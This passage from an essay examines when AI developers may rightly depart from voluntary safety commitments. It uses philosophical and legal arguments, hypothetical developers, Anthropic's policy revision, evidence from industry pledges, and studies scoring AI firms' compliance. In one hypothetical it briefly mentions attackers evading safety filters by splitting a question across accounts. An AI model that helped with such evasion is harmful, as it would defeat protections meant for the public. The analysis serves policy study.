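4. So the rule's own justification gives that person no reason to follow it here, and to follow it anyway is "superstitious rule-worship".

John Rawls had published a possible answer a year earlier in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). On one conception, rules are summaries of past experience, like advice on good writing, and people should ignore them when they do not help. On the other, rules define a practice. A baseball batter with three strikes cannot ask for a fourth on the grounds that it would be best on the whole. He can argue that baseball should change the rule, but he is out under the current one.

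Rawls thought that the purpose of promising, as a practice, is to let people give up their freedom to do whatever seems best later, so that others can plan. In his view, good results justify having the practice, but someone who breaks a promise merely because doing so seems best on the whole has misunderstood what a promise is. The practice does allow some excuses, such as extreme hardship that nobody foresaw.

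Smart could reply that Rawls has shown only that leaving the practice means breaking a promise, not that doing so is wrong when a person can see that it would do more good this once. Rawls's answer also assumes that everyone knows the rules of the practice. People broadly agree about what it means to promise a friend a lift, but not about what a developer means by a "commitment".

For an AI developer, the weak step in Smart's argument is the third, because a company whose revenue depends on a release cannot be completely confident that it is impartial. Smart accepted that people who suspect they are biased may do better to follow a rule. Anthropic's critics also do not worship rules. thezvi writes that essentially nobody, including people who think Anthropic should pause, wants it to pause only because it once said it would.

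### The toxin puzzle

Even a company that cares only about its own interests faces the question of whether it can rationally carry out a plan that no longer serves those interests. Gregory Kavka posed this question in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on your intention and will be in your account tomorrow morning, before it is time to drink.

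In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered money if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka argued that because you know this tonight, you cannot really intend to drink. The offer forbids hiring someone to punish you if you don't. A developer that promises to delay is in a similar position if it gains trust and new staff immediately but bears the loss later. The puzzle is closely related to time inconsistency, but Kavka asks whether a person can even form the intention.

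David Gauthier answered in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that it can be rational to drink the toxin. He compared carrying out the plan with never having adopted it. Someone who drinks has a million dollars and a bad day, which is better than having neither. A person who accepts this reasoning can form the intention to drink and get the money, which someone who always recalculates in the afternoon cannot do.

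Suppose Larch gains 6 units from publishing its rule, through better recruits and more trusting customers, and keeping the rule later causes a delay that loses it 4. It ends up with 2 if it keeps the rule, and with the whole 6 if it breaks the rule without losing any trust. Gauthier would tell Larch to keep the rule, because 2 is more than the 0 it would have had if it had never published the rule. If the delay lost it 9 units instead, keeping the rule would leave Larch with −3, worse off than if it had never made the commitment, and Gauthier's argument would no longer support keeping it.

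This test rules out accepting the benefits of a commitment and then dropping it at the first loss. But it counts only gains and losses to the company. An engineer who joined Larch because of the rule has the same complaint if Larch breaks it, whether the delay would have lost the company 4 units or 9. Kavka's billionaire, by contrast, has no complaint if you don't drink, because he was paying for an intention. Larch can also arrange a penalty for itself in advance, which Kavka's rules forbid.

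### When circumstances change

Lawyers have had to decide when changed circumstances excuse someone from keeping an agreement. In a seventeenth-century passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes held that only something new, arising after an agreement, can void it, because what did not stop someone from making a promise should not stop them from keeping it.

International law is at least as strict. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may withdraw over a fundamental change in circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty.

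In 1977, Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It later abandoned the project and tried to use this doctrine, citing the end of communism, the project's reduced profitability and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997 because it did not think these changes had radically transformed Hungary's obligations. The court also noted that the treaty allowed the parties to adapt the project as environmental knowledge grew.

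English contract law draws a similar line between impossibility and expense. In 1863, a court excused the owners of a music hall from providing it for concerts because it had burned down. In 1956, the House of Lords refused to excuse a builder who had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months but took 22 months because of a labour shortage. The work had become slower and more expensive, but it was still the work he had agreed to do. English courts also do not usually excuse someone whose own choice prevented them from keeping the contract.

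Safety frameworks are not treaties or contracts, but the same questions are useful. Competition would not excuse Anthropic, because its first policy already contained an emergency exception for a reckless rival. Weak government action would be a better excuse, since the strategy behind the policy depended partly on voluntary rules becoming law. But slow regulation only made pausing less useful and more expensive, much as the labour shortage made the builder's work more expensive. Pausing was still the same act Anthropic had described.

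Anthropic's commitment differs from a contract in a way that favours Anthropic. Courts enforce a contract to protect a particular party who bargained for performance, and they can often award money instead. If a pause really would endanger the public, insisting on it would hurt the people the commitment was meant to protect. That danger would be a reason to depart from the commitment, but it would not give Anthropic a general right to reconsider when circumstances change.

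### Four hard cases

Suppose Larch has a rule requiring filters to keep novices from getting expert help with nerve agents, but Alder has already released an equally capable model without filters. Novices can now get that help from Alder, so Larch has a fair case for relaxing this one safeguard, and a stronger one if the rule contains an escape clause. But Alder's model may not be available to everyone who could use Larch's. If 50 dangerous people want help and Alder's service does not operate where 10 of them live, Larch could still give those 10 help they couldn't get from Alder. Alder's release also doesn't reduce the risk that Larch's model will act against Larch. Larch should therefore suspend the filter requirement rather than abolish it, and restore it if Alder adds filters.

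In another case, the required safeguard turns out not to reduce the risk. Larch finds that attackers can get past even its best filters by splitting a question among several accounts. It no longer makes sense to wait for the filters, but Larch has more reason to hold the model back until it has something that works, because it now knows that the filters don't guard against the danger. On Riedener and Schwind's account, it may replace the filters with another measure that clearly protects people at least as well. It would be free of the duty altogether only if the safeguard were useless because the danger did not exist.

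Delay may also withhold a large benefit. Suppose that Larch's model could speed up the search for new antibiotics. This is not a selfish reason to break the commitment, so Raz's argument does not obviously exclude it. But almost every useful model would benefit someone sooner if its developer skipped the safeguards, and the people who wrote the rule knew this. Faggion cites a similar example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which someone who has promised spare money to an undeserving friend may have to pay him even though a hospital would use it better. A benefit far beyond anything they had in mind when writing the rule, such as stopping an epidemic, could justify an exception. Even then, Larch should look for the smallest one. If 40 supervised laboratories could produce nine-tenths of the benefit, the epidemic would justify giving them access but would be a poor reason to release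 the model to everyone.

Finally, Larch's managers may doubt their own impartiality. They cannot fault an argument for release, but they know they want its conclusion to be true. Smart's objection no longer applies, and Holton advises leaving the question closed. If a wrong departure does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, they would also need to be more than 91 per cent sure that departing from the rule is right. Yet their bias does not show that the rule is good, and following a badly written rule could do harm too. The sensible course is to follow the rule for now and have someone with no stake in the release judge the argument. This doubt can arise in any of the other cases, so Larch should not be the only judge of whether Alder's model is equivalent or the filters are useless.

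### Verdicts on Anthropic's choice

Most of the informed commentators discussed here think Anthropic was right not to keep the old policy as it stood, but they disagree about what should follow. GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause when it lacked the safeguards, but it would then fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, but it would then be tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add new measures. GovAI prefers the last option, although its first reaction to the rewritten policy was rather negative.

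GovAI says it is less worried partly because it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. That prediction may be accurate, but it is a poor excuse for the company. If it were a good one, a developer, like the profligate pal, would owe less because people had stopped believing its promises. GovAI's comparison also leaves out a narrower promise to pause.

Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, agrees that dropping the policy was right. In remarks thezvi reproduces, he calls the policy "obviously unworkable" given the company's aims and says Anthropic should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the old policy. He thinks a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and wanted to hold its rivals back too. But he thinks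 people who break promises should be held accountable, even when breaking them is right.

These views are consistent. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport may be right to take an injured stranger to hospital instead, but they still owe the friend an apology and probably the taxi fare. If their own careless driving caused the injury, they owe more. Habryka's complaint resembles this last case, since he thinks Anthropic could have foreseen that the policy would not work.

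thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly, which he considers much better than breaking the commitment silently or editing it just before a release. He still expects the company to pay a price in lost trust. He no longer accepts the word "committed" for anything in the new policy. Drake Thomas of Anthropic suggested "committed to under this policy", but thezvi and Habryka prefer "intending". thezvi has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

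Karnofsky asks people to judge such revisions on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He fears that companies will otherwise become afraid to admit mistakes and will keep rules that don't work. This is a good reason to forgive honest design errors. But if outsiders judge each change only by whether the new policy is better, they give the old commitment no weight, and nobody could safely have relied on it. Karnofsky's request suits a plan, which people expect its author to improve, but not a document that was presented as a public commitment.

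Punishment for broken commitments can also fall on the wrong company. A reader of thezvi's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety less seriously. If companies are punished for breaking promises but not for declining to make them, the safest course is to promise nothing. Critics can reduce this problem by judging developers with weak commitments at least as harshly, and by criticizing a company more for overstating a promise than for later correcting it.

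### What a developer owes after a justified departure

A developer that is right to depart from its rule should give notice as soon as its leaders seriously doubt that they will keep it, because people are still making plans based on the rule. Thomas says that drafts close to the final policy were widely available to Anthropic's staff for at least three months before its release. Job applicants and legislators had no such warning.

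The developer should also give reasons that others can test. It should say whether the rule was badly written, circumstances have changed, or the rule has become too burdensome, because each claim requires different evidence. For example, a developer that blames bad drafting should be able to identify a flaw that existed when the rule was adopted, while one that blames changed circumstances should be able to say when they changed.

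A developer that departs from a commitment should admit what risk remains, including its own part in creating it. Even a justified departure can leave the public in more danger than the developer had promised to allow. Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to contain such admissions. But Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, was concerned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing each departure separately instead of leaving readers to find it in a regular report.

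Some of the original duty may also remain after a promise is broken. Riedener and Schwind compare two cases. Nathan promises his children that he will give up tobacco, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, and he must also go back to not smoking, because their reason for wanting the promise still holds. Melody promises her partner to be faithful, then has a long affair that destroys the relationship. She owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she need not stay celibate after they separate. Larch's situation is like Nathan's. If it releases a model with filters that stop 95 attacks out of 100, it should still raise that to 99 as soon as it can, and limit who can use the model until then.

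The people who relied on the rule may need more specific help. If the engineer who turned down another job now wants to leave, Larch could offer her several months' pay. Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports may benefit the public, but they do little for someone in her position. Anthropic could ask staff who joined while the old commitment was in force whether they made important plans because of it.

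## How voluntary pledges have fared in other industries

A company may break a costly pledge even when it ought to keep it. Companies and scientists in other fields have made voluntary pledges for decades, long enough for researchers to see what happened when keeping them became expensive. Some of the best-known pledges concern toxic emissions, child labour, deforestation and genetic engineering.

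### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

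*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members pledged to follow more than 100 management practices but had no emissions targets to meet. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The trade association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

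To find out whether membership reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the reports that US factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Some 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and compared this with what it did emit:

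relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company's improvement was the year-to-year fall in this figure, averaged over its plants. The method compares members with non-members that make similar products, so a company does not look bad merely because its branch of the industry pollutes heavily.

Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither test showed any benefit from membership. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by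 about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to look responsible, since few outsiders could tell whether members had changed anything. The members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. However, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which covers more companies and more years, had similar results. It estimates that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

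### Child labour in cocoa

Unlike Responsible Care's members, who had no targets, the chocolate industry accepted targets with deadlines, and it missed them all. In 2001, after news reports of child slavery on West African cocoa farms, Congressman Eliot Engel tried to require labels showing that chocolate was free of child labour. The industry fought the proposal, according to the Child Labor Coalition's *Chocolate companies must do more to reduce widespread child labor*. Engel and Senator Tom Harkin then arranged a voluntary agreement, the Harkin–Engel Protocol, which eight of the largest companies joined.

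Cocoa companies promised to end the worst forms of child labour in their industry, with a first deadline of 2005. That year they got an extension to 2008, and in 2008 another to 2010, according to a campaigner in DW's *Cocoa farming, cheap chocolate and child labor*. ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) describes a 2010 declaration in which the industry, the US Department of Labor and the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana aimed instead to reduce the worst forms by 70 per cent by 2020. They missed that goal too, even though three governments had agreed to it, so outside approval does not by itself make a revised commitment reliable.

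These failures are on record because the US Department of Labor, a funder outside the industry, paid to measure child labour. It gave about $3.5 million to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Kysia, Sadhu and Onyango, *Assessing Progress in Reducing Child Labor in Cocoa Production*, 2020). The prevalence of child labour among farming households in the two countries' cocoa-growing areas rose from 31 to 45 per cent between 2008 and 2019 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Hazardous child labour in cocoa rose by 13 percentage points over the decade, but NORC's *Increase in Hazardous Child Labor in Cocoa Production* (2020) reports no such increase in the last five years and suggests that efforts to reduce it may have begun to work.

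The surveys show that the parties missed the target, but the protocol may still have had some effect. Cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62 per cent over the decade, and without the protocol the extra work might have drawn in even more children. NORC had no similar region without a protocol for comparison.

The companies had also promised to change what happened on farms they did not run. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that almost twenty years later, they still could not identify all the farms that grew their cocoa. A company in that position cannot keep such a promise through its own decisions alone, and may not know how far it is from keeping it.

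### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, Brazil's main soy traders agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The pledge concerned their own purchases, which they could control. The cut-off date later became July 2008, so traders could not buy soy from farms deforested after that. Auditors checked the suppliers. Abiove, the trade association involved, includes some of the world's largest grain companies, such as Cargill, Bunge and ADM, so a farmer who cleared forest to plant soy lost many potential buyers.

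Soterroni's *Weakening The Soy Moratorium In Brazil* says the moratorium is widely regarded as one of the most effective voluntary agreements for separating soy production from deforestation. It is harder to say how much forest it saved, because soy prices, cattle ranching and law enforcement also affect how much land people clear. DW cites a preliminary study by IPAM, a Brazilian research institute, which projects that ending the moratorium could increase Amazon deforestation by up to 30 per cent by 2045. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, so it is weak evidence of what the moratorium achieved.

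Farmers had a reasonable complaint about the Amazon soy moratorium. A farmer could obey Brazil's Forest Code, which requires landowners to preserve native vegetation, and still be unable to sell to the traders. Milling MEA's *Brazilian soy traders move to exit Amazon soy moratorium, raising deforestation concerns* reports that Aprosoja-MT, which represents soy farmers in the state of Mato Grosso, called the pact illegal and discriminatory.

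Politicians sided with the farmers. Mato Grosso passed a law in 2024 that took effect in 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). The national competition authority suspended the moratorium in August 2025, saying it could be anticompetitive, then lifted the suspension a month later, but only until the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).

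In early January 2026, Abiove announced it was leaving the Amazon soy moratorium. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* names a change in tax law on 1 January as a key factor. About two-thirds of the participating companies were no longer listed on the moratorium's website. AP's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* quotes environmentalists and officials who thought the withdrawal had essentially ended the agreement. Abiove replied that each company remained responsible for its own environmental commitments.

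The traders kept the pact going for nearly twenty years while their customers wanted it, and left when the state made membership expensive. They withdrew openly rather than secretly buying soy from cleared land. An outsider judging the pact in 2020 would have called it a success, and would have had little reason to expect lawmakers who wanted less restraint to threaten it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA experiments

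In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran a summer course she was attending, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the experiment, but the technique still advanced. Two years later another student in the laboratory, John Morrow, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits their experiment with increasing scientists' fears as well as their commercial hopes.

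In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the dangers. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as creating self-replicating DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to self-replicating DNA.

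Many scientists objected, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both helped organise the conference and had an interest in its reputation. No inspectors visited laboratories, so a secret violation could have gone unnoticed, though the field was small and its members knew a good deal about each other's work.

The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter, and decided that research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued such guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1995, most of these experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer accept that the scientists who had seen no danger were right. The field had therefore paused for a risk that did not exist, but it lost only months, and the conference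 set a date after which somebody would have to decide whether to continue the pause.

Researchers followed the rules less closely once money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar, which by then were official guidelines rather than a request from colleagues.

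Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubts that the Asilomar approach would settle later controversies. The scientists in 1974 raised the alarm about their own work before an organised opposition formed, and they wanted to continue it under rules not written by others. He thinks economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreements now make consensus much harder to reach.

### How much a typical programme achieves

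Famous pledges may be unusual, so it helps to look at more ordinary ones. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected studies of seven voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their summary, Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, reports effects of between zero and 28 per cent. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10 per cent, typically about 5 per cent.

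A US government programme called 33/50 asked companies to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies beat both goals. But the programme began in 1991 and measured cuts from 1988, so it counted reductions made in the three years before it started. Laws and an international treaty also required some of the cuts. One group of researchers left out two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that joining the programme had increased participants' emissions.

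Easy targets were a problem in Germany too. In 1995, industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent by 2005, and by 2000 they had met most of their targets. In the cement industry, the only one with good enough historical data, fuel efficiency improved about as fast under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades. The cement makers could therefore have met a target by continuing as before.

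Under Denmark's agreements, energy-intensive companies got back almost all of a new energy tax if they agreed to an audit and made every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that failed to follow through had to repay the whole rebate. Even so, the estimated savings were only 2 to 8 per cent. Across the programmes, better incentives did more to get companies to join than to increase how much each one changed.

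Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found similarly disappointing results, which Darnall attributes partly to weak goals, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that voluntary programmes can be worth having when a law is impossible or slow, but are hard to justify where people want major changes in behaviour. Although a 5 per cent energy saving is useful, a safety pledge that removes only 5 per cent of a serious danger leaves almost all of it in place.

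### Features of the pledges that held

The table compares the four main cases on the same points.

| | Responsible Care | Cocoa protocol | Soy Moratorium | DNA moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | No emissions targets | Deadlines, and a percentage from 2010 | Cut-off date for cleared land | Two defined kinds of experiment |
| Outside monitoring | None before 2005 | Government-funded surveys | Audits of suppliers | No formal checks |
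| Penalties | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | New deadlines instead | Pressure from customers | Colleagues' disapproval |
| Cost of compliance | Depended on each company's own goals | High, on farms the companies did not run | Bearable until 2026 | Seven months' delay |
| Parties | 130 to 160 companies | Eight large companies and thousands of farms | A group of large traders | A small research field |
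| Threat of regulation | Fear of stricter rules | Labelling law, then dropped | Later laws worked against the pact | Fear of rules written by others |
| Result | No measured cut in emissions | Every deadline missed | Largely kept, then abandoned | Kept, then replaced |

The soy traders and the DNA researchers kept their pledges while they were in force. Both groups had promised not to do a specific thing that was within their control. A trader could refuse a shipment and a scientist could postpone an experiment, but a chocolate company could not end child labour by instructing its own staff. Both groups were also small enough for members to notice what the others were doing, and at first neither lost much by complying.

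The cocoa protocol eventually had a numerical target, a deadline and an independent survey. These precise terms made its failure easy to see but did not prevent it. Vague terms probably make failure more likely as well as harder to detect. A chemical company could satisfy a code that asked for "ongoing reduction" with almost any effort, and an AI developer has similar latitude when a threshold is defined by the word "significantly".

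Penalties seem to matter most when somebody outside the industry imposes them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had reduced competition among those members.

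King later drew on such comparisons to list the features of effective programmes. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, these programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, use impartial evaluation, and have a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The need for such a forum supports Karnofsky's view that safety rules need room for revision. However, while the DNA guidelines changed as experiments showed that the danger was small, the cocoa deadlines changed because the companies had missed them.

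Outside checks have not always had a measurable effect. Responsible Care required certification by independent auditors from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined 1,460 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. This may be because auditors can check whether a company follows a set of management practices without checking whether it pollutes less.

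Responsible Care also seems to have reduced accidents before it had any outside auditors. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from about 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. An accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from its emissions falls on other people. Companies may therefore have used the programme's advice where it saved them money and neglected it elsewhere.

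The DNA moratorium is a different kind of exception, because scientists kept it without formal monitoring or penalties. These may have been unnecessary because few scientists were involved and the delay was short. If so, the case is weak evidence of whether a pledge to stop for years in a market worth billions would hold.

### Who joins, and which cases people study

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members differ before it has any effect. What a researcher sees when comparing them is

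observed gap = effect of the pledge + gap there would have been anyway.

Comparing a pledge's members with outsiders can overstate or understate its effect, depending on which firms join. Suppose members cut their emissions by 12 per cent and outsiders by 4 per cent, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the members were efficient companies that had already planned to cut by 10 per cent, the pledge achieved only 2 points, and the comparison makes it look better than it is. If they were laggards that joined to hide a poor record and would otherwise have cut by 1 per cent, the pledge achieved 11 points, and the comparison makes it look worse.

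Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this second term. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to be in Responsible Care but had no other connection with its later pollution, such as whether it had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. The association required its members to take part, so these companies were in the programme from the start whether or not they wanted to reduce pollution or disguise it. The method works only if long-standing members did not differ from other companies in other ways that affected their emissions, which nobody can fully verify. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, and Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2006) observe in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that evaluation is difficult without one.

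The cases may also be unrepresentative, because people write about pledges that succeeded or failed conspicuously, and rarely about those that a few companies quietly kept or forgot. Four hand-picked cases are also too few to separate the effects of six features. The soy pact differed from the cocoa protocol in what companies promised, how much it cost them and how easily they could trace their suppliers, so any of these could explain why it lasted longer.

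The results in the table also measure different things. For Responsible Care, researchers estimated how much members changed because of the programme. For cocoa, they measured whether the parties had reached a target. For the DNA moratorium, the only evidence is testimony that people stopped. A pledge can do well by one standard and badly by another. German cement makers improved no faster under their industry's pledge than before it. The chocolate companies broke their pledge but may still have kept some children out of dangerous work.

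## How AI developers have kept their own pledges

AI developers have a much shorter record than chemical companies or soy traders. It begins in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Developers have since made further promises at summits and in their own announcements. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work over safety concerns.

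### The White House commitments

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help the public recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

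In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and the whole group then settled the disagreements.

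| Indicators met, out of 30 | Score | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83% | OpenAI |
| 24 | 80% | Anthropic |
| 23 | 77% | Google |
| 22 | 73% | Microsoft |
| 20 | 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 16 | 53% | IBM |
| 15 | 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 13 | 43% | Cohere |
| 11 | 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 4 | 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53 per cent. The seven that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies signed, and are weak evidence of what signing changed. The same problem made Responsible Care hard to judge.

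Scores for individual pledges varied even more. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, but many got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The study gives this average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Meta scored zero for weight security but 67 per cent overall, because that pledge supplies only 3 of the 30 indicators, compared with 7 for public reporting.

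A zero does not prove that a company broke its word. Only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Roughly,

score = share of companies that complied × share of those that published evidence.

A score of 17 per cent would mean that 17 per cent of companies protected their weights if all of those companies published evidence of it, but 68 per cent if only a quarter of them did. The study provides no way to distinguish these cases.

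The pledge to share information shows more clearly which steps companies take readily. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing it, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Similarly, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, but only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

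Cost and visibility do not fully explain which pledges companies keep. Rewards for reporting flaws are fairly cheap, and companies have good reason to advertise them, yet the average score for that pledge was 34 per cent and eight companies scored zero.

The scoring was also generous in places and uncertain in others. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies pledged to "advance privacy", but the commitments don't describe what would count. The two scorers initially agreed in 76 per cent of cases, which is about halfway between full agreement and the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance, given that companies met about half the indicators. The scorers were trying to apply the text carefully, and a company's managers would presumably find it no easier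 to apply.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul pledge had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the results well after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, so at least four of the sixteen had not.

The twelve frameworks also scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk the developer would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development.

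Stelling and colleagues accept that such low scores may be natural in a field this young. Part of the shortfall is harder to excuse, because a company that adopted the best practice already used by its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a developer's behavior could be better or worse than its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also assesses companies' wider safety practices. However, the wording of a commitment limits what any study of compliance could find, because a company that promises only to consider pausing can comply by meeting to discuss it.

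### Two late documents

xAI met the February 2025 date with a draft. The draft covered future models rather than those the company was already offering, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May. The finished framework appeared in August, more than three months late. xAI could say in its defence that it had published something on time and that the later deadline was one it had set for itself. But a draft that exempts every existing model does little of what the Seoul promise was for.

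In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics answered that the information was already due because people were already using the model.

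Both positions depend on what counts as a release. Google had promised at the White House to report on significant public releases, and an experiment open to the public seems to fit those words. In its favour, Google did publish the model card, and the delay seems to have done no great harm. But a developer can choose the label, and if "experimental" postpones the duty to report, a company in a hurry will describe more of its releases as experiments.

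### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Researchers inside an AI company compete for computing power, so keeping the promise would leave substantially less for other work.

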